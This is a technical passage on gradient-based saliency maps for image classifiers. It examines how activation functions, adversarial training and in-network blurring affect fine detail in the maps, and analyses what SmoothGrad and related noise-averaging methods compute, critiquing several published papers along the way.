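The slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0, while the slope of softplus rises gradually, at a rate set by β. When β is 0.9, the slope of softplus is 0.29 at x = −1, 0.5 at x = 0 and 0.71 at x = 1. As β grows, softplus approaches ReLU.

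To measure how much fine detail a map holds, they defined its expected frequency. If Fourier analysis finds a share P(ω) of the map's power in waves of frequency ω, the expected frequency is the average

EF = ∫ ω · P(ω) dω.

Suppose a map has 90% of its power in waves of 2 cycles per image and 10% in waves of 50 cycles. Its expected frequency is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 50 = 6.8. If the power were evenly split, it would be 26. Before the calculation, Mehrpanah and colleagues replace each pixel's value with its rank, so that a few extreme pixels can't dominate. Faint scatter in a nearly black background then counts as much as the same scatter among bright pixels.

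Their second measure, the explanation gap, is the distance between a method's map and the raw gradient map. Many methods can be described as taking the gradient of a smoother stand-in S̃ for the real class score S. The gap is

G = ∫ ‖∇S(x) − ∇S̃(x)‖² dx

over the training images. The stand-in is usually out of reach, so in practice they report the absolute difference between the two maps' expected frequencies. The table gives averages over 1,000 images, in units that differ from those of the example above.

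| Network | Images | Expected frequency, raw gradient | Expected frequency, SmoothGrad | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, ReLU | Imagenette | 0.390 | 0.286 | 0.104 |
| The same design, softplus | Imagenette | 0.202 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | 0.263 | 0.247 | 0.017 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B16) | ImageNet | 0.222 | 0.221 | 0.001 |

Using softplus instead of ReLU nearly halved the expected frequency of the raw gradient map, while applying SmoothGrad to the ReLU network reduced it by about a quarter. On the softplus network, SmoothGrad reduced it only slightly further. The trend was the same on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Averaged over ten random starts per setting, expected frequency rose as β grew and softplus came closer to ReLU.

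This is good evidence that the activation function affects the specks, at least in small networks. The Imagenette network had five layers and no skip connections or batch normalization. The researchers stopped training at 60% validation accuracy so that networks with different activation functions would be equally accurate, while ResNet18 reaches almost 90% on the same ten classes. When they removed this accuracy limit and trained for about 200 epochs, the smoother networks ended up less accurate and the trend in fine detail became less clear.

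Batch normalization also greatly increased the fine detail in the maps, skip connections increased it slightly, and depth made little difference. Balduzzi and colleagues found that skip connections keep the gradients of different images more alike. Both findings can be true, because Balduzzi and colleagues compared gradients between images, while expected frequency compares neighbouring pixels within one map.

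### What a gap of zero means

Mehrpanah and colleagues treat the gap as a measure of unfaithfulness and conclude that the softplus network offers smooth maps without any loss of faithfulness. But the raw gradient map has a gap of zero for every network by definition, because the gap measures distance from that map.

In the sawtooth network from the section on jagged gradients, the raw gradient map shows pixel 1 as 1,024 times brighter than pixel 2, even though turning pixel 1 from black to white doesn't change the score. That map has a gap of zero. A map that showed pixel 2 as brighter would have a very large gap but would describe the effect of visible changes much better. The gap is therefore a good measure of faithfulness only when the question is about infinitesimal changes.

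The practical version of the gap is even cruder, because it compares only the expected frequency of each map. Turning a map upside down moves every bright pixel to the wrong place but leaves the expected frequency unchanged, so the measured gap between the original and the flipped map would be zero. Mehrpanah and colleagues count this insensitivity to shifts and rotations as an advantage. They also describe the gap as reflecting the amount of engineering that goes into a smoother map, which is more accurate than calling it a measure of faithfulness.

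They also offer a theorem to explain the results. It relates two kinds of frequency: how finely the values vary across the map, and how abruptly the score changes as pixel values change. According to the theorem, for data such as images whose neighbouring pixels are similar, a network whose score changes more abruptly has maps with more power in the finest waves.

The proof makes strong simplifications. It replaces the network with a kernel method, which scores an image by a weighted sum of its similarities to the training images. It covers a single training image, near one point where its pixel values cross those of the image being explained. The result describes how fast the power falls off as waves become infinitely fine, but a map 224 pixels wide cannot contain waves with more than 112 cycles across its width. Mehrpanah and colleagues advise caution about the kernel approach and sensibly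 rest their case partly on the experiments.

Even if the theorem holds for real networks, it doesn't support sparse reliance. The researchers write that maps are grainy because of the network's "reliance on high-frequency information", but they mean that the score changes abruptly. The sawtooth's output changes very abruptly, yet it depends little on any visible change to pixel 1.

### Vision transformers

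SmoothGrad hardly changed the amount of fine detail in the vision transformer's maps (0.222 before, 0.221 after). To test whether the activation function was the reason, Mehrpanah and colleagues trained two transformers from scratch on Imagenette, one with ReLU and one with GELU, the smooth function that transformers normally use. Their theory predicts more fine detail with ReLU, but they found slightly less (0.239, against 0.248 with GELU), and SmoothGrad changed neither figure. They conclude that the transformer's architecture matters more than its activation function, and suggest that their kernel may be the wrong one for transformers.

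SmoothGrad's small effect has two possible explanations. The transformer's gradient may change so little between noisy copies of the image that the averaged map is nearly the same as the original. Or the gradient may change a good deal, and the averaged map may highlight different pixels at the same level of detail. Expected frequency can't distinguish these cases, but comparing the two maps pixel by pixel would.

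Most of the fine detail in the transformer maps survived SmoothGrad's averaging. This fits with Muzellec and colleagues' finding that filtering out fine waves could still improve a transformer's SmoothGrad maps. If rapid fluctuation from one image to the next mainly caused the specks in transformer maps, averaging should have removed more of them. Some of the detail may instead come from a fixed source, such as the grid of patches that Bacha and George saw in their maps. A higher noise level might also remove more detail. SmoothGrad's effect was modest on ResNet50 too, a cut of about 6%, so its much larger effect on the small convolutional network is not a reliable guide to its effect on the networks people use.

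### Adversarial training

The most striking change in saliency maps comes from adversarial training, which chooses the network's weights θ by solving

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ],

where L is the loss, a measure of error, y is the correct label, δ is a perturbation of limited size and E is the average over the training images.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, trained networks adversarially on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and a simplified ImageNet with broad classes such as "dog" and "bird". The gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel looked like static for ordinary networks but followed the edges of the object for adversarially trained ones, even though the researchers only clipped and rescaled the gradients for display. On the simplified ImageNet, one form of this training used perturbations that changed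 each pixel by little more than one grey level.

These comparisons were visual, and Tsipras and colleagues call them only exploratory. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a survey of adversarial robustness, cautions that claims that robust networks match human perception rest mostly on pictures of what the networks have learned.

Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, measured how much gradient maps change when noise is added to the image, a test that doesn't depend on what a person expects to see. They used ordinary and adversarially trained versions of two ImageNet classifiers, GoogLeNet and ResNet50, and 1,735 photographs that all four networks labelled correctly. They compared the gradient maps before and after adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each photograph. The average rank correlation between the two maps was about 36 times as high for the adversarially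 trained networks as for the ordinary ones. Since a correlation can't exceed 1, the average for the ordinary networks must have been below 0.03, so the noise almost completely reshuffled their ranking of the pixels.

This supports the view that an ordinary network's gradient fluctuates, and shows that the fluctuation depends on training as well as architecture. But the robust networks were also much less accurate, so they must differ from the ordinary ones in more than the smoothness of their gradients. The ordinary ResNet50 classified 75.6% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, while the robust one classified 56.3% correctly.

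### Blurring inside the network

In March 2026, *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* reported an attempt to improve on adversarial training by adding a blur inside the network. After the first block of layers, the network applies a Gaussian filter three units wide to each feature map (the grid of outputs from one of the network's filters). It then recombines the blurred maps and adds the result to the originals. The blur is present during training and use, so it changes the network being explained, unlike spatial filtering of a finished saliency map.

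The researchers compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with the blur, on three convolutional designs. They used the Gini index to measure how concentrated each raw gradient map was. The index is 0 if all pixels are equally bright and close to 1 if a few pixels hold nearly all the brightness. To measure instability, they searched nearby images with the same label for the largest ratio of the relative change in the map to the change in the class scores. The last column is the score from a pixel-removal test, where higher is better.

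| Images | Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Concentration | Instability | Pixel-removal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 89.9% | 9.5% | 0.54 | 11.03 | 0.22 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Adversarial | 79.9% | 67.7% | 0.74 | 13.12 | 0.21 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Adversarial with blur | 80.3% | 66.8% | 0.73 | 11.77 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.9% | 4.8% | 0.49 | 2.33 | 0.20 |
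| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 80.5% | 54.3% | 0.68 | 2.55 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial with blur | 80.8% | 53.9% | 0.67 | 2.54 | 0.24 |
| Imagenette | Ordinary | 96.3% | 1.6% | 0.51 | 2.74 | 0.13 |
| Imagenette | Adversarial | 70.8% | 12.2% | 0.53 | 2.88 | 0.13 |
| Imagenette | Adversarial with blur | 66.6% | 13.5% | 0.54 | 2.77 | 0.19 |

On the first two collections, adversarial training made the maps much more concentrated. It had little effect on Imagenette, where the training perturbations were only one grey level, compared with about 25 on the others. Adversarial training alone changed the pixel-removal scores by only −0.01, 0.03 and 0, so the cleaner maps were barely better at identifying the pixels whose removal hurts the network's performance. Adding the blur made a noticeable difference only on Imagenette. Scores for different networks are also hard to compare, because one network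 may tolerate removed pixels better than another.

The researchers conclude that adversarial training makes maps less stable relative to the output and that the blur restores stability. On CIFAR-10, however, the blur reduced instability only from 2.55 to 2.54, and the ordinary network still had the lowest instability on all three datasets. The measure may also be unfair to robust networks because it divides by the change in the scores, which adversarial training is meant to reduce. If the scores change half as much while the map changes as much as before, instability doubles. The measure also divides each pixel's change by its original brightness, so a concentrated map, which has many nearly black pixels, can be rated unstable because of changes too faint to see. In a separate test that simply compared maps before and after adding random noise, adversarial training made the maps more stable,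 and the blur increased their stability further.

The researchers report no experiment with only the blur, so we can't tell how much it would clean the maps of an ordinary network. They leave transformers and larger image datasets to future work.

Sixty-five graduate students with experience in computer vision looked at raw gradient maps and rated, from 1 to 5, how far each map led them to trust the network's classification. The average ratings were 2.02 for ordinary networks, 3.08 for adversarially trained ones and 3.14 for those with the blur. When the students saw the three maps side by side, 58% chose the one from the network with the blur as the easiest to understand. Yet the ordinary networks were about ten percentage points more accurate on unaltered images from the two datasets used, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The students put more trust in the less accurate networks, which is a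 good reason not to use people's preferences as evidence of faithfulness.

### Different reliance or a smoother function?

A network's map can become cleaner because the network stops using certain inputs, even if its gradient was never jagged. Tsipras and colleagues give an example in which the label is 1 or −1. One feature matches the label 95% of the time. Each of d other features equals the label times a small number η, plus random noise with standard deviation 1.

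With d = 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, each weak feature has the right sign only about 51% of the time. But their average has a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 1/√10,000 = 0.01. The mean is therefore three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and the average gives the right label more than 99% of the time. A standard classifier can therefore average the weak features without using the strong one. If an attacker shifts every weak feature by 0.06 in the wrong direction, the mean of the average moves from 0.03 to −0.03 and the classifier is nearly always wrong. A robust classifier uses only the strong feature, which limits its accuracy to 95%.

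The standard classifier's map has 10,000 equally faint inputs, and the robust classifier's map has one bright input. Both classifiers are linear, so SmoothGrad would leave their maps unchanged. The robust classifier's map is cleaner because that classifier relies on a different input. The standard classifier's map is also accurate, but it shows diffuse reliance, in which thousands of inputs matter a little, rather than sparse reliance, in which a few matter a lot.

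Tsipras and colleagues found something similar in a linear classifier that told handwritten fives from sevens. After ordinary training, the classifier gave weight even to pixels only weakly correlated with the label, but after adversarial training it gave those pixels no weight.

A map can also become cleaner with no real change in which pixels the network relies on. Suppose the score is x₂ plus a hundredth of the ten-copy sawtooth of x₁. The derivative is 10.24 or −10.24 for pixel 1 and 1 for pixel 2, so pixel 1 is much brighter in the map. If a penalty on large gradients during training removes the teeth, pixel 1 turns black. But changing pixel 1 could never have moved the score by more than 0.01, so for practical purposes the network relies on pixel 2 with or without the penalty.

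Adversarial training penalises the increase in loss that an attacker can cause with changes of up to a set size, rather than steep slopes themselves. If the score rises and falls in steep but tiny steps as one pixel changes, that pixel alone is almost useless to an attacker. Small effects from 150,000 pixels could still add up to a large one. If adversarial training removes specks from the saliency map because those pixels help the attacker, they must have been able to move the score together, even if none mattered alone.

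### Changes that don't occur in photographs

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, tested how networks respond to different kinds of noise. Photographs make up a tiny part of all possible arrays of pixels. Mathematicians describe such a part as a manifold, a curved surface inside a larger space. Moving a shadow slightly can keep a photograph on this surface, while adding a little static can take it off.

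The gradient splits in the same way into an on-manifold part and an off-manifold part, at right angles to each other. If u is weak random noise of standard deviation σ, the score changes by about ∇S·u, and the average squared change is σ²‖∇S‖². The off-manifold part of the noise alone causes an average squared change of σ²‖∇S_off‖². Dividing the second by the first gives

‖∇S_off‖² / ‖∇S‖²,

which is also the off-manifold share of the gradient's squared length. If the on-manifold part has length 3 and the off-manifold part has length 4, the share is 16/25, or 64%. A network whose map is mostly static is therefore one that responds strongly to static, at least when the noise is very weak.

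Robust training can reduce a network's sensitivity to off-manifold changes without reducing its accuracy. A penalty on the squared gradient is the sum of penalties on its on-manifold and off-manifold parts. The network needs the on-manifold part to tell one photograph from another, but it never has to classify anything off the manifold. Srinivas and colleagues therefore expected training to shrink the off-manifold part first, and accuracy to fall only when the on-manifold part began to shrink.

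Researchers trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with several methods, each at a range of strengths. To separate on-manifold from off-manifold noise, they used an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, to estimate which directions stay on the manifold. They measured how far perturbations of a fixed size moved the network's output. Ordinary networks responded more to off-manifold noise than to on-manifold noise. As the strength of robust training increased, the off-manifold response fell while the on-manifold response stayed about the same. At still higher strengths, both responses fell, and accuracy fell sharply.

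Srinivas and colleagues compared the maps with the gradients of a diffusion model, a network that generates images. These gradients point towards more typical images of a class. The resemblance followed the same pattern, increasing with moderate robust training and then declining. This comparison concerns how the maps look, and the diffusion model is only a stand-in for the ideal classifier. The measurements of the output are more informative because they describe behaviour.

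These results suggest that many specks are real sensitivities that play little part in classifying ordinary photographs. The random patch from the previous section is a simple example, if it was the same in every training image. A bright pixel there correctly shows that altering the patch would change the network's output, but it doesn't explain how the network told one photograph from another.

This can't be the whole effect of adversarial training as people usually apply it. The robust networks of Bansal and colleagues and those in the 2026 experiments lost between 10 and 26 percentage points of accuracy, so they must have given up features that helped with ordinary photographs, as the robust classifier did in the example with 10,000 weak features.

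Srinivas and colleagues also argue that the ideal classifier's gradient highlights only the "signal", the part of the image that carries information about the label. In the haze example from the previous section, however, pixel 2 has no connection with the label, so their definition makes it a distractor, yet the best classifier subtracts it and therefore gives it a non-zero gradient. The claim needs the further assumption that the distractor doesn't help the classifier interpret the signal.

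That assumption holds in their own test, which placed a letter "A" beside handwritten digits. A ResNet18 with standard training responded less to noise on the letter than on the digit, and adversarial training made the difference much larger. This agrees with Shah and colleagues' finding that adversarial training removes feature leakage.

Training a network to have cleaner gradients can also make it more robust. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) trained classifiers directly to have gradients that match human perception, and the classifiers became significantly harder to attack. This change in how the networks responded to real perturbations would be surprising if the specks were purely a matter of display.

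### When one network's map starts to look like another's

Smoothing an ordinary network's map can make it look more like the raw map of a robust one. Bansal and colleagues applied SmoothGrad to the ordinary ResNet50, using 50 to 800 noisy copies of each image, and compared the result with the robust ResNet50's raw gradient map. In one example, the similarity rose from 0.52 without smoothing to 0.67 with 50 copies and 0.74 with 800, on an index that equals 1 for identical pictures. On average, it rose by a factor of up to about 1.4.

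They regard this as a danger because a viewer could mistake one network for the other. The danger is real if the ordinary network relies on static-like patterns that the robust one does not use. A clean map would then hide the weakness that makes the ordinary network easy to attack.

Faithful maps of the two networks should resemble each other somewhat, though, because both networks labelled the photograph correctly. Fluctuations in the ordinary network's gradient would hide this resemblance, and smoothing could reveal it. But smoothing may also make almost any two maps more similar. Comparing the smoothed map with the robust network's map of a different photograph would show how much of the increase in similarity comes from smoothness alone.

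## What does averaging over noisy copies of an image compute?

SmoothGrad estimates the gradient of the network's average class score over copies of the image with random noise added. The raw gradient map describes how infinitesimal changes to one image affect the score, while the averaged map describes the score's overall trend across the noisy copies. Averaging can remove gradient artefacts and reveal pixels that the raw map misses. The result depends on how much noise we add, and a small change in the order of operations can undo most of the benefit.

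### The procedure

Smilkov and colleagues wanted a weighted average of the gradient over all the images near the original. Computing this exactly is intractable with so many pixels, so they sampled:

1. Choose a noise level σ and a number of copies n.
2. For each copy, draw a separate random number for every colour value of every pixel from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and add it to the image.
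3. Run the network on each copy and compute the raw gradient.
4. Average the n gradients, entry by entry.
5. Turn the average into a picture, for example by taking absolute values and capping the brightest 1%.

In symbols, with M for the raw gradient and εₖ for the noise in copy k,

M̂(x) = (1/n) Σₖ M(x + εₖ).

"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" recommends a noise level σ of 10% to 20% of the pixel range, chosen by eye using Inception v3 and photographs of gazelles and other objects. The best level varied from image to image. The maps changed little beyond 50 copies, so a typical SmoothGrad map takes 50 forward and backward passes, compared with one for a raw gradient map. The same averaging works with any gradient method, and the paper also applies it to integrated gradients.

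The pixel range is the range of numbers the network receives, which often isn't 0 to 1. *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives it as −2.12 to 2.64 for ImageNet photographs after the usual rescaling, so noise of 15% has a standard deviation of 0.71. The examples below use a range of 0 to 1.

### The gradient of an averaged score

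Let S̃(x) be the average score over all possible noisy copies of the image x:

S̃(x) = E[S(x + ε)].

If we move x slightly, every noisy copy moves by the same amount. The change in the average score is therefore the average of the changes in the copies' scores, so

∇S̃(x) = E[∇S(x + ε)].

SmoothGrad estimates the right-hand side, and the estimate converges on it as n grows. The left-hand side is the ordinary gradient of S̃ instead of S. Zhou and colleagues describe the same operation as a convolution, which replaces the value at each point with a weighted average of the values around it. S̃ is S convolved with a Gaussian.

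The identity requires that S has no sudden jumps and that its slopes don't grow too fast. ReLU networks satisfy both conditions because they are made of linear pieces that meet at the joins. S̃ has no sharp joins, so its gradient changes gradually as the image changes.

Averaging over more copies brings the map closer to ∇S̃, not the raw gradient. S̃ is also an example of the smoother stand-in that the explanation gap compares with the original network. Whether ∇S̃ is better to look at than the raw gradient depends on how S behaves between the image and the noisy copies.

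### A pixel with a ripple

Suppose that a score depends on one pixel through

S(x) = x + 0.01·sin(500x).

The score rises by about 1 as the pixel goes from black to white. The ripple never moves it by more than 0.01, and each ripple is only about three grey levels wide. But the derivative is

S′(x) = 1 + 5·cos(500x),

which runs from −4 to 6. A raw gradient map could show this pixel as six times too bright, as black, or with the wrong sign, depending on where its value happens to fall.

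With Gaussian noise, the average derivative becomes

S̃′(x) = 1 + 5·cos(500x)·e^(−(500σ)²/2).

At σ = 0.01 the last factor is e^(−12.5), or about 0.000004, so the average is 1 to within 0.00002. At σ = 0.001 the factor is 0.88, and the average can still be as high as 5.4. The noise removes the effect only if it is nearly as large as the width of the ripple.

That is the result for an unlimited number of copies. The derivative in a single copy has a standard deviation of about 3.5 around the average, so the mean of 50 copies has a standard error of 3.5/√50, or about 0.5. Halving that error takes 200 copies. If many pixels have ripples like this one, their estimates with 50 copies will scatter widely around 1 and look like specks.

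Smilkov and colleagues saw little change beyond 50 copies, but the specks left at that point may be sampling error rather than part of S̃. Going from 50 copies to 100 reduces sampling error by only 29%, a difference that is hard to see. In the example by Bansal and colleagues from the previous section, an ordinary network's map became noticeably more like a robust network's between 50 and 800 copies, so the 50-copy map had not converged. To check for sampling error, one can make two maps of the same image, each with fresh noise. Specks that appear in only one map are sampling error.

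Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, reached the opposite conclusion about what the average does. They expanded it as a Taylor series, which for one pixel begins

S̃′ = S′ + (σ²/2)·S‴ + (σ⁴/8)·S⁽⁵⁾ + …

None of these terms is a smoothed gradient, so they concluded that SmoothGrad "does not make the gradient of the score function smooth". But the full series equals the convolution. In the ripple example at σ = 0.01, the terms multiply the cosine by 1 − 12.5 + 78.1 − 325.5 and so on, which sums to e^(−12.5). The higher-order terms cancel the ripple. The series also assumes that the score has many derivatives, whereas all derivatives beyond the first are zero inside each linear piece of a ReLU network.

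Their pictures are more useful than their conclusion. They used noise with a standard deviation of only 0.025, at most 2.5% of the range on any usual pixel scale, yet the SmoothGrad maps from Inception v3 were generally cleaner than the raw ones. If that holds beyond the few images they show, much of the gradient's fluctuation must happen over small changes to the image.

### Averaging before or after discarding the sign

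The identity for SmoothGrad applies to signed gradients. If the software takes absolute values before averaging, it computes E[|∇S|], which Sarpong and Commey point out is not the gradient of any smoothed network. The ten-copy sawtooth, whose slope alternates between 1024 and −1024, shows why the order matters. For a mid-grey pixel and moderate noise, the signed average is close to zero, correctly reflecting the pixel's small steady effect on the score. The average of the absolute values is 1024, so the speck remains at full brightness.

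Papers differ on whether SmoothGrad averages signed gradients or their sizes. Smilkov and colleagues' formula averages signed gradients. *BayesGrad* (Akita, Nakago and colleagues, 2018), a paper on predicting the properties of chemical compounds, defines SmoothGrad as an average of gradient sizes. Sarpong and Commey also put the absolute value inside the average in their main formula, then warn about the consequence. Two implementations of SmoothGrad can therefore produce different maps.

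Two named variants discard the sign deliberately. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of the gradients:

(1/n) Σₖ M(x + εₖ)².

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* defines VarGrad as the variance of the gradients over the noisy copies. The variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average, so SmoothGrad-Squared equals VarGrad plus the square of SmoothGrad.

The table compares these maps for three pixels at σ = 0.15, with unlimited copies. The peaked pixel is mid-grey, and its score falls if it becomes lighter or darker.

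| Pixel | SmoothGrad (signed) | Average of absolute values | SmoothGrad-Squared | VarGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady: S = 2x | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Rippled: S = x + 0.01·sin(500x) | 1 | 3.25 | 13.5 | 12.5 |
| Peaked: S = 1 − 4(x − 0.5)² | 0 | 0.96 | 1.44 | 1.44 |

Turning the steady pixel from black to white changes the score by 2, and doing the same to the rippled pixel changes it by about 1. The signed average correctly ranks the steady pixel first, but the other three rank the rippled pixel first. Increasing σ does not fix this, because the squares of the steep slopes do not cancel.

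VarGrad is the furthest from measuring influence. Seo and colleagues showed that it depends only on how the gradient changes around the image, not on the gradient at the image itself. A linear network has the same gradient everywhere, so its VarGrad map is blank, however strongly the network relies on a pixel. Sarpong and Commey write that VarGrad, like SmoothGrad, can be viewed as estimating the gradient of a smoothed network. That cannot be right, because smoothing a linear network doesn't make its gradient zero.

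The signed average can also mislead, because it can miss pixels that affect the score. Blacking out the peaked pixel lowers the score from 1 to 0, but SmoothGrad gives it no brightness at any noise level, because the positive slopes on one side of the peak cancel the negative slopes on the other. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) identifies the general problem. When the noise is symmetric around the image, the signed average registers only effects that change sign when the change to the image is reversed. The paper recommends squared gradients partly for this reason. Squared gradients, however, exaggerate rippled pixels.

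### Averaging over images does not blur the map

SmoothGrad averages each pixel's derivative over noisy copies of the image. The entry for pixel 5 in the final map, for example, is the average of the derivatives with respect to pixel 5 at those noisy images. SmoothGrad never mixes the derivatives of different pixels, so the common comparison to blurring a photograph is misleading.

Suppose the score is S = 3x₅, so the network depends on a single pixel. The derivative with respect to x₅ is 3 in every noisy copy, so the SmoothGrad map has one bright pixel at any σ. A spatial blur that replaces each value with the average of the 3-by-3 block around it would instead turn the bright pixel into nine fainter ones, each with a value of 1/3, even though eight of them have no influence on the score.

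A scattered map can therefore stay scattered after averaging. If a network responded steadily to 50 isolated pixels, SmoothGrad would show 50 isolated specks, and with enough copies they would stand out more clearly from the fluctuating background. SmoothGrad weakens such a speck only if the network's dependence on the pixel varies within the range of the noise.

The two operations also remove different artefacts. Striding can produce a regular grid in the gradient. If the layers above are linear, the grid is the same in every noisy copy's gradient, so SmoothGrad keeps it. Spatial filters such as FORGrad can smooth it out.

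Max-pooling behaves differently because it sends the whole gradient to the largest value in each block. In a block of 0.71, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.69, that is the first value. If noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 reaches all four values, each is the largest in roughly a quarter of the copies, and averaging spreads the gradient almost evenly over the block. The result looks like a blur, but it reflects how the network responds when those values change. If the first value were 2.0, it would be the largest in every copy and keep the whole gradient.

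### Slopes that lie further away

Averaging can also brighten a pixel that is black in the raw map. Suppose that the score jumps from 0 to 1 as a pixel passes 0.5, and that the pixel's value is 0.8. The score is flat there, so the raw derivative is 0. The averaged score is

S̃(x) = Φ((x − 0.5)/σ),

where Φ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below a given value. At σ = 0.15 the pixel is two standard deviations above the jump, and S̃ has a slope of 0.36. This is saturation, and the noise partly corrects it by reaching the place where the score changes.

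A perfect jump breaks the identity between the two gradients, because the derivative is zero on both sides and every copy would return zero. A ReLU network has to use a steep ramp instead, such as

S(x) = 50·ReLU(x − 0.49) − 50·ReLU(x − 0.51),

which rises from 0 to 1 between 0.49 and 0.51. The average derivative is again 0.36, but only 0.7% of the noisy copies land on the ramp, and each of those contributes 50. In a run of 50 copies there is a 70% chance that none do, so the pixel stays black. In the other runs its value is at least 1, nearly three times too high. With so few copies, a saturated pixel like this one will appear in some maps and not in others.

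The correction depends heavily on σ. For the ramp pixel, the average derivative is nearly zero at σ = 0.05, 0.36 at 0.15, 0.81 at 0.3 and 0.59 at 0.6. SmoothGrad detects the ramp only if it lies within two or three standard deviations of the pixel's current value, whereas integrated gradients would detect it anywhere between the reference and the image.

### The best linear fit

The average gradient can also be computed without differentiating the network. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, used a result called Stein's lemma to show that

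E[∂S/∂xᵢ (x + ε)] = cov(S(x + ε), εᵢ) / σ².

The right-hand side requires only scores. We repeatedly add noise to the image, record the score each time, and measure how closely the score varies with the noise in pixel i.

The same expression gives the slope for pixel i when we fit a linear function to the scores of the noisy copies by least squares. LIME does something similar, and Agarwal and colleagues call their version C-LIME, for "continuous". It is simpler than the original LIME, which weights copies by their distance from the input, penalises complicated explanations, and by default sorts input values into bins. SmoothGrad and C-LIME give the same map if they use the same Gaussian noise and an unlimited number of copies.

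The raw gradient map gives the weights of a linear function that approximates the network close to the image, while SmoothGrad gives the weights of the linear function that best approximates the network across all the noisy copies.

The best linear fit may still be poor, and the map doesn't show how good the fit is. The linear function accounts for 99.8% of the variation in the score for the rippled pixel at σ = 0.15, but none of the variation for the peaked pixel.

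The two methods are equivalent only in the limit of infinitely many copies. Fitting 150,528 slopes by least squares takes at least as many copies as there are slopes, so 50 copies are too few for C-LIME on a photograph. Each SmoothGrad copy, however, supplies a derivative for every pixel. Agarwal and colleagues prove bounds on the number of copies needed that grow slightly faster than the number of inputs for C-LIME, but only with the logarithm of the number of inputs for SmoothGrad. In tests on data from areas such as online shopping and finance, both methods needed far fewer copies than the bounds suggested, and SmoothGrad converged faster.

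They also prove that smoothing limits how quickly the map can change. If the raw gradient is never longer than G, the smoothed gradient changes by at most a constant times G/σ per unit of distance between two images, so doubling the noise halves the limit. Their dependence on σ is right, but their constant of 1/2 is too small, because for S = |x| the rate at zero is about 0.8/σ. The limit guarantees stability for any network with bounded slopes, even one whose smoothed map poorly describes what it does with the original photograph.

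### How far the copies are from the image

SmoothGrad is usually described as averaging over nearby images. The usual noise levels put the copies a long way off. If we add noise of standard deviation σ to d numbers, the image moves a distance of about σ√d. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and σ = 0.15, that is

0.15 × √150,528 ≈ 58.

On this scale, changing one colour value from its minimum to its maximum moves the image by 1, and an all-black image is 388 from an all-white one. The distance between the original and a noisy copy hardly varies from copy to copy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1. The copies therefore lie on a thin shell around the original, and practically none of them is close to it.

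However, a copy typically moves only 0.15 in any single direction chosen beforehand. The total distance is large because noise moves the image a little in each of 150,528 directions. Adding noise to a photograph of a gazelle hardly brings it any closer to a particular photograph of a zebra, because nearly all of the movement is in directions that correspond to static, in which ordinary photographs do not vary.

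*NoiseGrad* (Bykov, Hedström and colleagues, 2021) found that noise of 10% to 20% significantly reduced the classifier's accuracy, so some of the gradients in the average come from images that the network gets wrong. The paper suggests that SmoothGrad works best at these levels because some copies reach the decision boundary, where the network switches from one label to another and its output is steepest.

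That is plausible for probabilities, because their gradients nearly vanish when the network is certain, so copies near the boundary would dominate the average. It is less convincing for class scores, because there is no reason to expect them to be steepest where two of them are equal. The drop in accuracy shows that some copies cross the boundary, but not that the useful part of the map comes from those copies. One could test the idea by comparing the average over copies that keep the label with the average over copies that lose it.

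A network trained on noisy images should process the noisy copies better. Smilkov and colleagues found that training on noisy images also made the maps cleaner, and that combining this training with SmoothGrad gave the most coherent maps.

### Noise in the weights

Because of their hypothesis, Bykov and colleagues added noise to the network's weights instead of the image. Their method, NoiseGrad, multiplies each weight by a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation σ, computes the gradient for the altered network, and averages the gradients over many altered networks. Altering either the inputs or the weights of a ReLU unit can switch it on or off, so the two kinds of noise have similar effects on a jagged gradient.

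The recommended noise level σ is the one that removes about 5% of the network's accuracy above chance. With ten equally common classes, chance accuracy is 10%, so a network with 90% accuracy should fall to 86%. FusionGrad adds noise to both the image and the weights, at half the usual level for each. It averages 100 gradients, from ten noisy images for each of ten altered networks.

The average is again an exact gradient, this time of the mean score of the altered networks. If the image is clean, no copy contains static, but the gradients come from damaged versions of the network that someone wants explained. These versions also stay close to one trained network, so averaging over them doesn't remove the differences between training runs that Woerl and colleagues measured.

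Akita and colleagues had averaged over weights three years earlier, by randomly switching off units. They chose this method because adding Gaussian noise to the description of an atom produces something that no longer describes an atom. They trained 30 networks to recognise compounds containing a particular ring of atoms, each on 1,000 examples, and scored how well the maps picked out the ring. The average scores were 0.506 for raw gradients, 0.514 for noise in the input and 0.544 for noise in the weights. The gain from input noise is small compared with the variation between networks, which was about 0.04. Photographs tolerate noise better than molecules do, so this result is weak evidence about images.

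### Pixels brighter than white

Zhou and colleagues object that much of the noise produces pixel values that no image can have. Noise has a 50% chance of making a white pixel brighter than white, or a black pixel darker than black. At σ = 0.2, a mid-grey pixel leaves the valid range in only 1.2% of copies. In 1,000 ImageNet photographs at that noise level, 12.62% of the noisy values were out of range, and every photograph had some. Zhou and colleagues argue that the network's behaviour on such values is meaningless, and that this is why specks remain however many copies we average.

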